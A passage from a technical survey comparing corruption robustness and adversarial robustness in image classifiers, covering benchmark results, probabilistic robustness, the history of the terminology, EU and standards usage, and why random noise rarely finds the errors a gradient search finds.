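Better training alone has lowered the mean corruption error (mCE) of old designs. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Suppress and Diversify*, list an mCE of 76.7% for the ordinary ResNet-50 and 66.5% for the same design trained with a modern recipe. ConvNeXt-base, a newer network, has an mCE of 53.6%.

The largest gains come from vision foundation models, general-purpose networks that turn a picture into a list of numbers called an embedding, on which others can train a small classifier. *DINOv3* (2025) reports an ImageNet-C error score of 19.6 for its model, against 24.1 for the predecessor DINOv2 and 30.0 for SigLIP 2. These models received pictures at 448 by 448 pixels or more, so their scores are not directly comparable with those of older networks.

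The training data make these scores harder to interpret. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) points out that image collections from the web already contain blur and JPEG artefacts, so most of ImageNet-C is no longer new to models trained on those collections. The paper introduces six types of distortion designed to be new even to such models, and tests both models and people on them. The best models matched or beat the best human observers. Familiarity with the corruptions may well inflate ImageNet-C scores, but it can't fully explain the progress.

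Small models still misclassify many corrupted images. *Later Is Better* (2026) tested two small vision transformers with methods that save computation by reducing the number of image pieces the networks process. On two harder sets of synthetic corruptions at the highest severity, average accuracy was between 41% and 51%. Accuracy was only 16% to 17% on one corruption that imitates bit errors.

Everyday edits reduce accuracy less. In *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) applied nine kinds of edit to ImageNet pictures, at strengths meant to reflect realistic editing. They tested a classifier based on OpenAI's CLIP that was not trained on ImageNet labels, and Meta's DINOv2 with a classifier layer on top. The table gives the accuracy of each in percent for some of the edits.

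| Edit | CLIP | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.4 | 86.6 |
| Contrast | 67.3 | 86.4 |
| Gaussian noise | 66.0 | 85.7 |
| Frost | 61.4 | 83.6 |
| Defocus blur | 60.1 | 82.2 |
| Glass blur | 59.0 | 82.9 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that the foundation models are generally not robust, mainly because their embeddings move a lot. The effect on accuracy looks more modest, particularly for noise, which lowers CLIP's accuracy by 2.4 percentage points and DINOv2's by 0.9. The effect is larger on a dataset of food images, where frost lowers CLIP's accuracy from 92.0% to 79.3%.

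Some errors on corrupted images do not show a weakness in the network. *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark that reuses ImageNet-C, leaves out the highest severity of corruption because it often hides the object completely. A perfect score at that severity may therefore be impossible for any network or person.

### Two differences in one contrast

The usual comparison between corruption robustness and adversarial robustness changes both whether the perturbations depend on the network and whether the score is an average over perturbations or the result for the worst one. If a network labels 90% of pictures correctly under random noise and 5% under projected gradient descent, we can't tell how much of the gap comes from each change.

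*VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested vision-language models on multiple-choice questions about pictures corrupted in 133 fixed ways. It reported both the typical effect and the largest drop in accuracy under any one setting. Molmo2-8B answered 88.4% of the questions correctly with unaltered pictures. Its accuracy fell by about 2 points on average, calculated from the paper's figures, and by 33.9 points in the worst setting. Both numbers are for the same model and the same list of corruptions, so the whole gap comes from reporting the worst setting instead of the average.

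In experiments on universal perturbations by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, random vectors drawn from directions fitted to a network changed almost four times as many labels as random vectors of the same length drawn without such fitting. Both results are averages over random draws, so the increase comes from the fitting.

The four combinations look like this:

| | Average over perturbations | Worst perturbation |
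|---|---|---|
| Candidates fixed without the network | mCE on ImageNet-C | Largest drop over 133 settings, as in Saxena and colleagues |
| Candidates produced with the network's help | Random vectors from directions fitted to a network | Projected gradient descent on each picture |

Noise distributions fitted to a particular network also belong in the lower left cell, and a later section deals with them.

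The two differences are separate but not fully independent, because finding the worst perturbation in any list requires looking at the network's answers. Even an adversarial search picks from a set fixed without reference to the network, namely all perturbations with a norm of at most ε. The important difference is how much choice the search has. Choosing one of 133 settings amounts to about seven yes-or-no decisions (2⁷ = 128), while the gradient sign method makes 3,072 of them, one for the sign of each value in a CIFAR-10 picture.

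### The worst of T random samples

Suppose we draw T random perturbations for each picture and count the picture as a failure if any of them causes an error. The distribution wasn't fitted to the network, but we select the failing perturbation because of the network's answer. By the definition in the previous section, it is therefore an adversarial perturbation, though one found by a very weak search.

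The strength of an attack that tries random perturbations depends on q, the share of perturbations that cause an error on the image, and T, the number of independent samples. The chance that at least one sample causes an error is 1 − (1 − q)ᵀ. The panda photograph was classified as a miniature poodle in 0.1% of its noisy copies, so its q is at least 0.001. If q is 0.001, the chance of finding an error is 0.1% with one sample, about 10% with 100, and 63% with 1,000. The same network can therefore appear very robust or quite fragile under the same noise, depending on T.

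Sutton and colleagues found that large random noise caused an error on 41% of vulnerable pictures, counting a picture if at least one of 2,000 noise samples did so. If each affected picture failed only once, the average error rate was 41%/2,000, or about 0.02%.

Sampling more noise may still not find a perturbation that causes an error. In the linear example of the previous section, one random choice of signs had less than one chance in 10²⁸ of causing an error, so a billion samples would have less than one chance in 10¹⁹ of causing even one error.

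Random sampling works much better when a perturbation has only a few adjustable numbers. A rotation combined with a shift has three: the angle and the horizontal and vertical distances. *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (2017) describes a test that draws ten such transformations at random and keeps the one with the highest loss. The loss has so many separate peaks that gradient-based methods can miss the worst transformation. Accuracy on a single random transformation was significantly higher than on the worst one allowed. *Affine-Invariant Robust Training* (2020) notes that increasing the number of samples moves this kind of test from a random choice towards an exhaustive grid search.

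*Addressing Model Vulnerability to Distributional Shifts over Image Transformation Sets* (2019) looks for damaging combinations of image transformations by random search and by an evolutionary method. We could list every candidate in the random search before running the network. The evolutionary method instead uses the network's results on earlier candidates to produce later ones, so the candidates themselves depend on the network.

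### The worst of a fixed list

With a fixed list of corruptions, we can pick the worst one for the whole dataset or the worst one for each picture. Suppose a network gets 10% of pictures wrong in fog and a different 10% wrong under noise. Picking the worst corruption for the whole dataset gives 90% accuracy, the same as the average over the two corruptions. Picking the worst for each picture gives 80%. Choosing between these two measures is the same as choosing where to put the minimum in the formula by Hendrycks and Dietterich.

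Saxena and colleagues score a model on the setting that is worst for the whole dataset. Their results show that this is useful even without an attacker, because an average over 133 mostly harmless settings can hide the few harmful ones. A strong reduction in brightness lowered accuracy by an average of 1.6 points across nine models, while the mildest level of glass blur lowered it by 8.1. Severity levels rank the strengths of one corruption, so they can't be used to predict which corruption will do the most damage.

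Liu and colleagues take the worst case for each picture. They apply an edit at five evenly spaced strengths and measure how far apart the resulting embeddings are. One of their measures is the distance between the two embeddings that are farthest apart, and another is the radius of the smallest ball that contains them all. Liu and colleagues require of any good measure that widening the range of strengths never make a model look more robust. Both measures meet this requirement, but an average would not, because adding a few very mild edits improves the average.

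All of these scores, including the worst over the 133 settings, give little information about perturbations outside the list. A network could pass all 133 and fail under a slightly different blur.

### A test set of pictures that a network got wrong

ImageNet-A is a set of unedited photographs that its makers selected because a ResNet-50 had misclassified them. *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification* (2021) calls these "natural adversarial examples". The name is a little misleading, since nobody perturbed the photographs. There are no originals to compare them with, so neither formula at the start of this section applies directly.

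The pictures were selected using a ResNet-50, so that network does badly on them by construction. For every other network, the set is fixed in advance and the score is an ordinary average. As with transferred adversarial examples, the pictures are tailored to one network and are hard for others only to the extent that those share its weaknesses. A fair comparison therefore has to leave out the ResNet-50, and perhaps its close relatives.

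Modern models have few of these weaknesses. *DINOv3* reports that the model of that name reaches 86.9% accuracy on the difficult photographs of ImageNet-A, while PEcore, another foundation model, reaches 89.0%. DINOv3 does better on the corrupted images of ImageNet-C, with an error score of 19.6 compared with 22.7 for PEcore, so the two abilities are evidently not quite the same.

### Allowing a small share of failures

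An average can hide pictures that fail often, while a worst case lets a single failure outweigh any number of successes. Probabilistic robustness is a compromise. It counts a network as robust on a picture if no more than a small share ρ of random perturbations cause an error. *PRBench* (2025), which compares 13 training methods on this measure and on adversarial robustness, credits the idea to Webb and colleagues. Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, turned it into a training goal, which is to minimise

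P over (x, y) of [ P over δ ~ r of (f(x + δ) ≠ y) > ρ ]

Here r is a fixed distribution of perturbations, such as the uniform distribution over all perturbations within the budget. The inner probability, called q above, is the share of perturbations that make the network fail on one picture. The outer probability is the share of pictures for which q exceeds ρ.

The measure can distinguish cases that have the same average accuracy. If every picture fails under 10% of perturbations, the average accuracy is 90%, but no picture passes at ρ = 5%. If one picture in ten fails under all perturbations and the rest never fail, the average accuracy is still 90%, but 90% of pictures pass.

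Probabilistic robustness is also closely related to the worst of T samples. A picture with q = 1% has a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of passing a test on 100 random samples. A worst-of-100 test therefore approximates probabilistic robustness with ρ = 1%, except that pictures with q near 1% pass or fail by chance.

Robey and colleagues' main theoretical result concerns how much this kind of robustness reduces ordinary accuracy. They analyse artificial data in which two classes form round Gaussian clouds in d dimensions, and draw perturbations uniformly from a ball of radius ε. They compare the error of the best probabilistically robust linear classifier, counting failures by the formula above, with the lowest error any classifier could reach on unperturbed data. For any fixed ρ above 0 and up to 1/2, the gap shrinks at least as fast as 1/√d. For ρ = 0, which allows no failures, the gap does not vanish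 however large d becomes.

A linear classifier has a flat boundary, which cuts a cap off the ball of perturbed copies around a picture. The picture passes as long as the cap contains no more than a share ρ of the ball. To withstand every perturbation, the classifier must keep its boundary at least ε from the picture. If it may fail on a share ρ, it only needs a distance of v, at which the cap contains exactly that share. With ρ = 1%, v is about 0.88ε in three dimensions. In the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 picture, it is only about 0.04ε, because nearly all of the ball's volume lies close to any flat slice through its centre.

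This means probabilistic robustness takes little computation, but it also limits what the method can protect against. Robey and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10, allowing each pixel value to change by up to 8/255. Counting failures gives no useful gradient for training, so their method minimises the average loss over the fraction ρ of random samples with the highest loss. The table compares the resulting network with two others. All figures except the average are percentages of pictures.

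| Training | Unaltered pictures correct | Average accuracy over random perturbations | Pictures that pass with ρ = 1% | Correct under projected gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.38 | 91.31 | 79.17 | 1.25 |
| Probabilistic | 93.82 | 93.77 | 88.55 | 0.71 |
| Adversarial | 84.38 | 84.15 | 82.32 | 47.07 |

The ordinary network averages 91.31%, but only 79.17% of pictures pass. Probabilistic training raises that share by more than nine percentage points with almost no loss of accuracy on unaltered pictures. However, a search within the same budget still finds perturbations that fool the resulting network on more than 99% of pictures.

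Lowering ρ brings the goal closer to adversarial robustness, and Robey and colleagues found that smaller values improved adversarial accuracy with some loss of ordinary accuracy. However, ruling out the failures in the linear example would require a ρ below one in 10²⁸, and no one could draw enough random samples to check whether a network meets that threshold.

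## How the two kinds of robustness got their names

Researchers compared random errors with worst-case errors long before anyone trained an image classifier. The contrast appears in communication theory, the theory of learning from faulty data, and work on spam filters. All three fields have used the word "adversarial", so it is hard to show that any one of them supplied the modern terms.

### Random and worst-case errors in communication

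A message sent over a noisy line may arrive with some of its bits flipped. Error-correcting codes add extra bits so that the receiver can work out the original message. Guruswami and Smith, in *Optimal Rate Code Constructions for Computationally Simple Channels*, describe two schools of thought on how to model these errors, both dating from the start of the field. In 1948, Claude Shannon treated errors as random events with known probabilities. In 1950, Richard Hamming's work suggested a worst-case or adversarial model, which allows any pattern of errors up to a set number.

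The choice of model makes a large difference to how much a sender can transmit. The rate of a code is the number of message bits per transmitted bit. If the line flips each bit independently with probability p, the highest reliable rate is 1 − H(p), where

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

With p = 0.25, H(p) is about 0.81, so 1,000 transmitted bits can carry about 189 bits of message. If an adversary may flip any quarter of the bits, the achievable rate falls to zero as transmissions get longer.

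This is roughly because a code turns each message into a longer string of bits, called a codeword, and in any large code some pairs of codewords differ in at most about half of their bits. If the adversary flips half of the bits in which two such codewords differ, or about a quarter of all bits, the result is midway between them, and the receiver can't tell which one the sender transmitted. Random flips would do the same damage only if they happened to fall on the right bits.

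Guruswami and Smith also study a model in between, the additive or oblivious channel. It can flip up to a fraction p of the bits in any pattern. The pattern may depend on the code and even on the message, but not on random choices that the sender makes while encoding. For this channel, they construct codes with rates that approach 1 − H(p), the same limit as for random errors. An adversary who cannot see the sender's random choices therefore lowers the achievable rate hardly more than random noise does.

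The worst-case model is useful even when nobody is interfering with the line. Some codes that work well for independent errors fail badly when errors come in long runs, as they do on many lines. A code that withstands every pattern of up to a given number of errors also withstands runs within that limit, and its designer doesn't need to know how the line behaves.

### Random and malicious noise in training data

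Learning theory has a similar contrast, but there the noise usually affects the training examples rather than the pictures a trained classifier receives later. Valiant (1985), in *Learning Disjunction of Conjunctions*, introduced what became known as the malicious error model. Independently for each training example, the learner receives a correctly labelled example with probability 1 − η, and with probability η an adversary chooses both the example and its label.

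Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning From Noisy Examples*, studied a milder model called the Classification Noise Process. Every example is genuine, but each label is independently wrong with probability η. Kearns (1998), in *Efficient Noise-Tolerant Learning From Statistical Queries*, credits them with the first study of random label noise in learning theory.

Their illustration is a customs official who searches travellers' luggage in order to learn what smugglers look like. Now and then the official overlooks a smuggler's stash or catches an innocent traveller whose bag contains someone else's contraband. Suppose the official is choosing among a fixed set of rules and wants one that is wrong about fewer than 5% of travellers. A rule that is wrong about a share d of travellers disagrees with a noisy example with probability

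d(1 − η) + (1 − d)η = η + d(1 − 2η)

If 40% of the labels are wrong, the correct rule disagrees with 40% of the labels, and a rule that is wrong about 5% of travellers disagrees with 41%. Given enough examples, the official can find a good rule by counting disagreements. This works for any η below one half, but it takes more examples as η approaches one half.

Malicious errors can defeat the official at a much lower rate. Suppose two rules disagree only about travellers with red suitcases, who make up 5% of all travellers, and an adversary controls 4.76% of the examples. The adversary submits only red-suitcase travellers, all with the wrong label. Genuine red-suitcase examples make up 5% of the remaining 95.24%, which is also 4.76% of the total. The official therefore sees "smuggler" and "not a smuggler" equally often for red suitcases, whichever rule is correct, and more data will not help.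 *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound* gives the general limit as ε/(1 + ε), where ε is the error rate the learner is allowed, and this is 4.76% when ε is 5%.

In *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, Kearns and Li used "malicious" for worst-case errors, whether or not anyone meant harm. They gave the adversary unlimited computing power and full knowledge of the learning algorithm's state, but the causes of error they mention include an occasionally faulty teacher, unreliable communication equipment and hardware faults. They chose the worst case because such faults are unpredictable and they did not want to assume that the errors had a convenient form.

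"Noise" could also mean corruption chosen partly or wholly by an adversary. Under malicious noise, the examples to corrupt are picked at random, but the adversary chooses what they become. Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?*, compare this with "nasty noise", where the adversary also picks which examples to corrupt. *Learning Halfspaces with Malicious Noise* uses "adversarial label noise" for a setting in which labels may be wrong but the examples are intact.

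These older meanings can still cause confusion, because "robust to noise" may refer to wrong labels during training or to grainy pictures during use. Wrong labels and altered inputs can also occur together. *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* (Montasser, 2023) includes a chapter on learning to resist adversarial examples when some training labels are randomly wrong.

### How "adversarial" came to mean a small change to a picture

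Work on spam filtering shifted attention to the inputs a trained classifier receives. In *Adversarial Classification* (2004), Dalvi and colleagues modelled the problem as a game between a classifier and an adversary who alters messages to get them past it. The word "adversary" was literal, since spammers were people with an obvious motive.

The word "adversarial" fitted less well in 2013, when Szegedy and colleagues gave the name "adversarial examples" to images they had altered with an optimisation procedure, because they were studying networks rather than attacking anyone. Montasser credits them and Biggio and colleagues, who published the same year, with showing that slight changes to images can fool recognition systems. From then on, the "adversary" in most image experiments was an optimisation procedure that the researchers ran themselves.

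The term also became narrower after Mądry and colleagues made searching for perturbations within a fixed norm limit the standard test. In most image papers, "adversarial robustness" then meant resistance to every perturbation within a small norm limit, whereas a spammer who rewrites a message has no comparable limit on how many letters to change.

Some authors still use the word broadly. Montasser's examples include small stickers on traffic signs intended to fool self-driving cars. Such a sticker is plainly visible, and it can turn a white patch of a sign black, which changes the affected pixel values by up to the whole scale, far more than a budget of 8/255 allows.

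The narrow meaning has made results easier to compare, because laboratories can test their networks against the same budget. But Drenkow and colleagues call this way of defining perturbations "arbitrary and overly-constrained" and point out that common corruptions often exceed the limits. Salt-and-pepper noise, for instance, turns some pixels fully black or white. A single pixel that goes from 0 to 1 gives the perturbation an ℓ∞ norm of 1, about 32 times the usual budget of 8/255, although a person would hardly notice it. A network that withstands every change within the budget is therefore not guaranteed to withstand even one such pixel.

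### Names for robustness to everything else

Robustness to changes that are not tailored to the network has no settled name. Fawzi and colleagues wrote of robustness to random noise in 2015, and Hendrycks and Dietterich introduced "corruption robustness" in 2019 to cover blur and weather as well. Drenkow and colleagues used "non-adversarial robustness" in their 2021 review. Tocchetti, Corti and colleagues preferred "natural robustness" in *A.I. Robustness* (2022), but took their definition almost word for word from Drenkow and colleagues. Wang, Ai and colleagues returned to "corruption robustness" in *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (2024), and Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues returned to "natural robustness" in *Lost in Vagueness* (2025).

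All of these surveys call the other kind "adversarial robustness", but their definitions do not all divide the two kinds in the same way.

| Source | Name for the non-adversarial kind | What counts as adversarial | What counts as non-adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and Dietterich | Corruption robustness | The worst perturbation within a budget | The average over a fixed set of corruptions |
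| Drenkow and colleagues | Non-adversarial robustness | Perturbations "explicitly optimized to fool the model" | Alterations "entirely independent of the deep learning model" |
| Tocchetti and colleagues | Natural robustness | "imperceptible, non-random modifications of the input" | "naturally-induced image corruptions or alterations" |
| Wang and colleagues | Corruption robustness | "deliberate adversarial attacks" | "unintended changes in data" |
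| Tamponi and colleagues | Natural robustness | "intentional manipulations of the input data" | Perturbations "that occur spontaneously in the deployment environment" |

Drenkow and colleagues classify a perturbation by whether it was fitted to the model, while the criterion in the surveys from 2024 and 2025 is whether somebody made it on purpose. The two criteria usually lead to the same classification, because perturbations computed from a network's gradient are mostly deliberate, and fog is neither deliberate nor fitted to a model. They differ when a person deliberately uses noise that was not fitted to the model.

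The surveys also disagree about distribution shift, which occurs when the pictures a classifier is used on differ systematically from its training pictures. Tamponi and colleagues treat natural robustness and robustness to distribution shift as the same thing. Drenkow and colleagues distinguish them. In their view, using a street-sign classifier in another country is a shift because the signs change, but a rare snowstorm at home is not. Gaussian noise might or might not count as a shift, depending on whether the original cameras sometimes produced it.

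"Natural" is a slightly odd name for what researchers usually measure. Drenkow and colleagues found that software generated most test corruptions, including those in ImageNet-C. "Corruption robustness" avoids this problem but is broader than noise robustness. Noise still deserves separate attention because, of 31 studies that compared several types of corruption, 20 found that noise did the most harm and five found that blur did.

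The meaning of "robustness" on its own is even less settled. Tocchetti and colleagues start from a general definition, "the insensitivity of a model's performance to miscalculations of its parameters". This concerns errors in the network's weights, but both kinds of robustness they then describe concern changes to its input. Drenkow and colleagues searched for papers on robustness in computer vision without including "adversarial" in their search terms, yet nearly half of the papers they excluded were solely about adversarial robustness.

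### Standards and laws

The German standards organisation DIN adopted some of this vocabulary in a 2020 specification, DIN SPEC 92001-2, which includes both kinds of robustness. As Wang and colleagues summarise it, adversarial robustness addresses "deliberate attacks through carefully crafted harmful inputs", and corruption robustness addresses differences between the data available in development and the data encountered in use. The specification treats resistance to rotations and shifts, called spatial robustness, as part of corruption robustness.

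That last category is awkward because a tester can also search for the most damaging rotation. The result would have the form of a corruption, but it would also count as an adversarial example because of how the tester found it.

International standards tend to use "robustness" for both. The 2022 draft of ISO/IEC 25059, a quality model for AI systems, defines it as the degree to which a system can "maintain its level of performance under any circumstances". These include adversarial inputs and harsh environmental conditions. No classifier could meet this definition if it were taken literally, because enough noise or fog removes all trace of the object from an image.

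The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, instead puts attacks under a different heading. Bueno Momcilovic, Buesser and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Assuring EU AI Act Compliance and Adversarial Robustness of LLMs*, paraphrase the relevant duties for providers of high-risk systems, such as some used in healthcare or law enforcement:

- Article 15(4) requires robustness and resilience regarding "errors, faults or inconsistencies".
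- Article 15(5) requires cybersecurity measures against adversarial attacks and poisoning attacks.

A poisoning attack corrupts the training data, so Article 15(5) covers deliberate versions of both Valiant's malicious errors and the adversarial examples of 2013. A medical classifier's misreading of a scan falls most naturally under Article 15(4) if camera noise caused it, and under Article 15(5) if somebody altered the pixels to cause it. The Act therefore treats what researchers call adversarial robustness largely as a matter of cybersecurity, and what it calls robustness is closer to what they call natural or corruption robustness.

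It is less clear what a provider must do to comply. Tamponi and colleagues object that the Act's robustness provisions set general objectives without metrics or thresholds, and they expect the planned standards to remain too generic. Providers will wait longer for an answer because the EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system.

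On 9 November 2026, the US government's standards agency, NIST, released a draft taxonomy and glossary of adversarial machine learning, open for comment until 18 December (NIST, 2026). It focuses on attacks against what the agency calls "Agentic SI Systems", where SI stands for "Super Intelligence". It sorts attacks partly by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Random noise has none of these, so it fits poorly into such a taxonomy.

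### Intent or method of selection

A perturbation can be called adversarial even when nobody is attacking the network. For example, a company might run projected gradient descent on its own classifier to find weaknesses before anyone else does. The "adversary" in such a test stands only for the worst case, much as it stood for faulty hardware in Kearns and Li's work.

The common phrase "adversarial noise" is also misleading, because much of this noise is not random. The gradient sign method, for example, produces the same perturbation every time it is given the same network and picture. The definition by Tocchetti and colleagues includes the word "non-random", but this is too strict. Projected gradient descent usually begins at a random point, and an attacker can also find an adversarial perturbation by sampling ordinary noise until one sample causes an error.

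Attackers can also use noise without any such selection. Suppose someone adds Gaussian noise to a forbidden picture, hoping that an automatic filter will miss it. This is adversarial under Tamponi and colleagues' definition, because the person manipulates the picture to mislead the filter, but not under Drenkow and colleagues' criterion, because the noise does not depend on the filter. A single noisy copy may have little chance of getting through, but someone with the same intent who can keep submitting new copies may well succeed.

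Still, there are good reasons to care about intent. An attacker who finds a weakness can exploit it repeatedly, whereas fog does not become more frequent because a classifier fails in it. An error that random noise would cause once in a million pictures may then occur in every picture the attacker submits. Intent also affects which defences make sense, since limiting how many pictures a customer can submit may slow an attacker but does nothing about fog. And some systems have few attackers to worry about. Tamponi and colleagues consider protection against attacks crucial for self-driving cars but say it may not matter for an epidemiologist's model that forecasts the spread of a virus.

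The method of selection, however, seems the better basis for comparing measurements of robustness. A network's answer depends on the perturbed picture, not on why someone perturbed it, but the way they chose the perturbation helps predict the damage. In the linear aeroplane classifier described earlier, changes matched to the weights moved the score far more than random changes of the same size, and would do so whether a thief or a safety tester made them. Similarly, in the oblivious channel of Guruswami and Smith, hostile errors can't depend on the sender's random choices, and so they harm the sender little more than random errors do.

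How a perturbation was selected is also easier to verify, because experimenters can state exactly whether their procedure used a network's weights, gradients or answers. Perturbations can transfer between networks, so experimenters reporting a test result need to name the network used in the search, which readers can't learn from the word "adversarial" alone.

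## Why random noise rarely finds the errors that a search finds

In high dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any given direction, including the one that leads straight to the decision boundary. Random noise therefore moves an image mostly parallel to the boundary and only slightly towards it. If the boundary is flat and the input has d dimensions, noise has to be roughly √d times as long as the smallest adversarial perturbation before it is likely to change the network's answer.

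### The distance along a random direction

Suppose a picture lies a distance r from a flat boundary. Let n be the vector of length 1 that points from the picture straight at the boundary (the normal). The smallest adversarial perturbation is then a step of length r along n.

A step of length t along some other vector v, also of length 1, brings the picture closer to the boundary by t(n·v), where n·v is the sum of the products of the two vectors' entries. The step reaches the boundary when t(n·v) = r, so

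t = r / (n·v)

To find the typical size of n·v for a random v, we can rotate the axes of the input space so that n lies along the first axis. Then n·v is simply the first entry of v. The squares of v's d entries add up to 1, and a random direction favours no axis, so each square averages 1/d. The typical size of n·v is therefore 1/√d, and the typical distance to the boundary is r√d. (Half of all random vectors point away from the boundary, and for those the distance applies to the opposite direction.)

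The factor √d is about 55 for a CIFAR-10 picture and 388 for an ImageNet picture. In the linear aeroplane classifier described earlier, the boundary is 0.36 from the picture, so a typical random direction meets it only at a distance of about 20. This is more than ten times the length of a change of 8/255 in every colour value.

Fawzi and colleagues proved a version of this law for linear classifiers in 2015. They bounded the radius that a sphere around a picture can reach before more than a small share of its surface lies beyond the boundary. For a share of 1% in 3,072 dimensions, the bounds are 17r and 38r. The actual radius is about 24r, because n·v exceeds 2.33/√d for 1% of random directions.

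They also measured both distances for support vector machines, an older type of classifier whose boundary can be flat or curved. The two tasks were to tell handwritten 4s from 5s and to tell aeroplanes from cars in CIFAR-10. They scaled every picture to a length of 1 and used 500 random samples to estimate the noise length at which 1% of the samples changed the answer.

| Task | Boundary | Smallest adversarial change | Noise length for 1% changed | Ratio |
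|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 or 5 | Flat | 0.08 | 0.97 | 12 |
| 4 or 5 | Quadratic | 0.19 | 2.15 | 11 |
| 4 or 5 | Cubic | 0.24 | 2.51 | 10 |
| Aeroplane or car | Flat | 0.04 | 0.94 | 24 |
| Aeroplane or car | Quadratic | 0.03 | 0.73 | 24 |
| Aeroplane or car | Cubic | 0.04 | 0.89 | 22 |

For a flat boundary, the ratio should be 12 for the digits and 24 for the photographs. The measured ratios are very close to these values, even for the curved boundaries. The ratios for the photographs are rough because the published distances have only one significant figure.

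### The worst perturbation in a random subspace

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, extended the law to cases between random noise and a full adversarial search. They pick m random directions and search the subspace of all their combinations for the smallest perturbation that changes the answer. They call this perturbation semi-random noise. With m = 1, the search is limited to one random line. With m = d, it is an ordinary adversarial search.

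The derivation is much the same as before. Part of the normal n lies within the subspace, and the squared length of that part averages m/d, because it contains m of the d squared entries. The best perturbation in the subspace follows this part of n. Each unit of its length brings the picture closer to the boundary by about √(m/d), so the distance to the boundary is about

r√(d/m)

If m is 1% of d, the factor is √100 = 10, whatever the dimension. For CIFAR-10, 1% of d is about 31 random directions, and for ImageNet it is about 1,505.

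In their 2015 paper, Fawzi and colleagues found that the smallest adversarial perturbation for two ImageNet networks, VGG-16 and VGG-19, was about 0.3% as long as the picture, with both treated as vectors. A perturbation 10 times as long would still be very small, at about 3% of the picture's length. Noise in a single random direction that was 388 times as long would be longer than the picture.

Searching a subspace also takes far less work than drawing random samples until one works. A single random direction would need n·v to be about 0.1 to match the best combination of 31 directions in CIFAR-10, and only about one in 80 million does. An attacker who can see the network's probabilities could instead estimate the gradient within the subspace by submitting 31 slightly altered copies of the picture.

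Semi-random noise is therefore tailored to the network, even though its subspace is not. In the work on universal perturbations, by contrast, the researchers fitted the subspace to the network and then chose a random vector within it.

### Why the law is less precise for one direction

For linear classifiers, Fawzi and colleagues prove that the semi-random distance r_S satisfies

√ζ₁ × r√(d/m) ≤ r_S ≤ √ζ₂ × r√(d/m)

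with high probability. The factors ζ₁ and ζ₂ depend on m and on how much risk of failure we accept, but not on d. For a single boundary and a guarantee of at least 90%, their formulas give these limits:

| Random directions (m) | Lower limit (√ζ₁) | Upper limit (√ζ₂) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31 | 33 |
| 10 | 0.61 | 2.2 |
| 250 | 0.90 | 1.13 |

The limits for m = 1 are loose mainly because the distance varies widely. A single random line can run almost parallel to the boundary and meet it only very far away. For the middle 90% of random lines, the exact range is 0.51 to 16 times r√d, and the median is about 1.5 times r√d. The average is infinite because of the nearly parallel lines. For a single direction, √d therefore gives only the order of magnitude of the distance.

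When the random subspace has hundreds of directions, their large and small components along the normal average out. For a linear classifier with 1,000 classes and a random subspace with 1% as many dimensions as ImageNet images, the factor is, by the theorem, between 9.2 and 10.9 with probability at least 90%.

### When the boundary bends

A neural network's boundary can be curved, and even a slight curve matters for a perturbation that extends far sideways. If the boundary curves like a sphere of radius R, it deviates from its flat approximation by about s²/(2R) at a sideways distance s. For semi-random noise, s is about r√(d/m), so the deviation is about r²d/(2Rm). The law still holds approximately if this deviation is small compared with r.

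Fawzi and colleagues make this precise with their own measure of curvature. At each point of the boundary between two classes, they fit the largest possible ball on each side that touches the boundary there, and keep the smaller of the two. The curvature κ is 1 divided by the smallest such radius anywhere on the boundary. A flat boundary has κ = 0, and a sphere of radius R has κ = 1/R. Their condition is

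κr ≤ (0.2/ζ₂) × (m/d)

where r is the distance to that boundary. If it holds, the semi-random distance obeys the same law as for a linear classifier, with the lower limit multiplied by 0.875 and the upper limit by 1.45.

When m is 1% of d and ζ₂ is close to 1, the condition requires every ball to have a radius of at least 500r. By the estimate above, such a boundary moves by only about 0.1r over the relevant distance. The condition is far stricter for a single random direction (m = 1). On ImageNet, the radius would have to exceed 750,000r, and the large value of ζ₂ raises this about a thousandfold.

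The condition applies separately to each pair of classes. This matters because the boundaries between three classes can meet in a sharp corner, even in a linear classifier, and no large ball fits into a corner. Classes whose boundaries are far from the picture do not need to meet the condition.

### Tests on neural networks

Fawzi and colleagues tested the law on four networks. For each of 1,000 pictures per network, they drew a new random subspace, searched it for the smallest perturbation that changed the answer, and divided the perturbation's length by the length the law predicts, r√(d/m). A result of 1 means the prediction was exact. The table gives the mean and standard deviation for three sizes of subspace.

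| Network | m = d/4 (factor 2) | m = d/36 (factor 6) | m = d/100 (factor 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 1.00 ± 0.06 | 1.03 ± 0.20 | 1.05 ± 0.34 |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 1.01 ± 0.03 | 1.04 ± 0.10 | 1.10 ± 0.19 |
| VGG-F, ImageNet | 1.00 ± 0.01 | 1.03 ± 0.04 | 1.04 ± 0.06 |
| VGG-19, ImageNet | 1.00 ± 0.01 | 1.02 ± 0.05 | 1.04 ± 0.08 |

At 1% of the dimensions, semi-random noise was on average between 10.4 and 11 times as long as the smallest adversarial perturbation, close to the predicted 10 times. The large spread for MNIST is consistent with the law, because 1% of 784 dimensions is only about eight directions, and even a perfectly flat boundary would produce a standard deviation of about a third by chance.

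These averages do not cover single random directions, since even the smallest ImageNet subspace had about 1,505 dimensions. In the paper's example for m = 1, VGG-F labelled a photograph of a cauliflower as an artichoke after a plainly visible perturbation in one random direction. A perturbation from ten random directions, where the predicted factor is 123 instead of 388, was much harder to see.

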